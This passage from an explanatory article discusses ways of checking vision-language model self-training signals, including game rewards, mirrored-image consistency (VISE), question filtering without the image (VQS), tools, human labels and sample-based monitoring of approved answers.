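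Players can win by noticing a difference even if they describe the photograph incorrectly. If every player counts one mug too many, three of them report two mugs and the fourth reports one. They still identify the odd one out, and training reinforces the miscount along with the winning vote. A game also rewards only the details that affect its outcome. He and colleagues add that such methods often rely on other models or tools to create the game's data.

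### Deliberately altered images

VISE tests whether a model reads an image consistently by rewarding it for finding the same region after a known transformation. If an image is 1,000 units wide and a mug extends from 100 to 300, the mug should extend from 700 to 900 in a mirror image. A model that ignores the image is unlikely to pass this test, but one that mistakes a bowl for the mug passes easily, because the bowl moves in the same way. In comparisons by Heakl and colleagues, VISE lowered scores at every model size on MMStar and on LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning with images, so learning to track a region evidently doesn't teach a model to reason about it.

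Another check is to remove the image. VQS has its parser try each question four times without the image and drops the question if more than half of the guesses are right. This removes questions that a model could answer from the wording alone, but it doesn't test whether the answers to the remaining questions are correct. Without this filter, the 2-billion-parameter solver scored 0.6 points lower.

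### Tools

A program makes no arithmetic mistakes, but its answer depends on the parser reading the numbers correctly. In one VQS example, the parser read 1,334 for China and 340 for the United States from an infographic, and the program computed a difference of 994. If the parser had misread the United States figure as 840, the program would have computed 494, and only checking the image again could have revealed the error.

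Rewording a question can also stop it from matching a correct calculation. The parser rewrites each question in more natural language, and neither the fact checks nor the attempts without the image test whether the new version still matches what the program computed. Heakl and colleagues inspected 437 rewritten questions and found that at least 99% still matched their programs. In all four of the largest model's failures, the rewrite had swapped the two years in a comparison, which made the right answer wrong.

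Specialised tools that read text or locate objects could supply evidence about the image itself. They would help most where their errors differ from the model's, and only for properties they can measure. No such tool can determine whether a description omits the most important thing in a picture.

### Fresh human labels

People can judge open-ended descriptions, and they don't share the model's weights. But their labels are expensive and become less useful as the model changes, because they describe mistakes it may no longer make. People also disagree about subjective qualities such as style.

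Monitoring needs far fewer labels than training does. If about 80% of a model's approved answers are correct, a random sample of 400 measures that share with a standard error of 2 percentage points. Comparing samples from two rounds would usually reveal a fall of 6 points or more. A developer could do this after every round, and could stop training or retrain the critic when the share falls. The sample should come from answers the model has approved, because it will learn from these, and they include errors that the policy makes and the critic misses, such as a miscounted mug.
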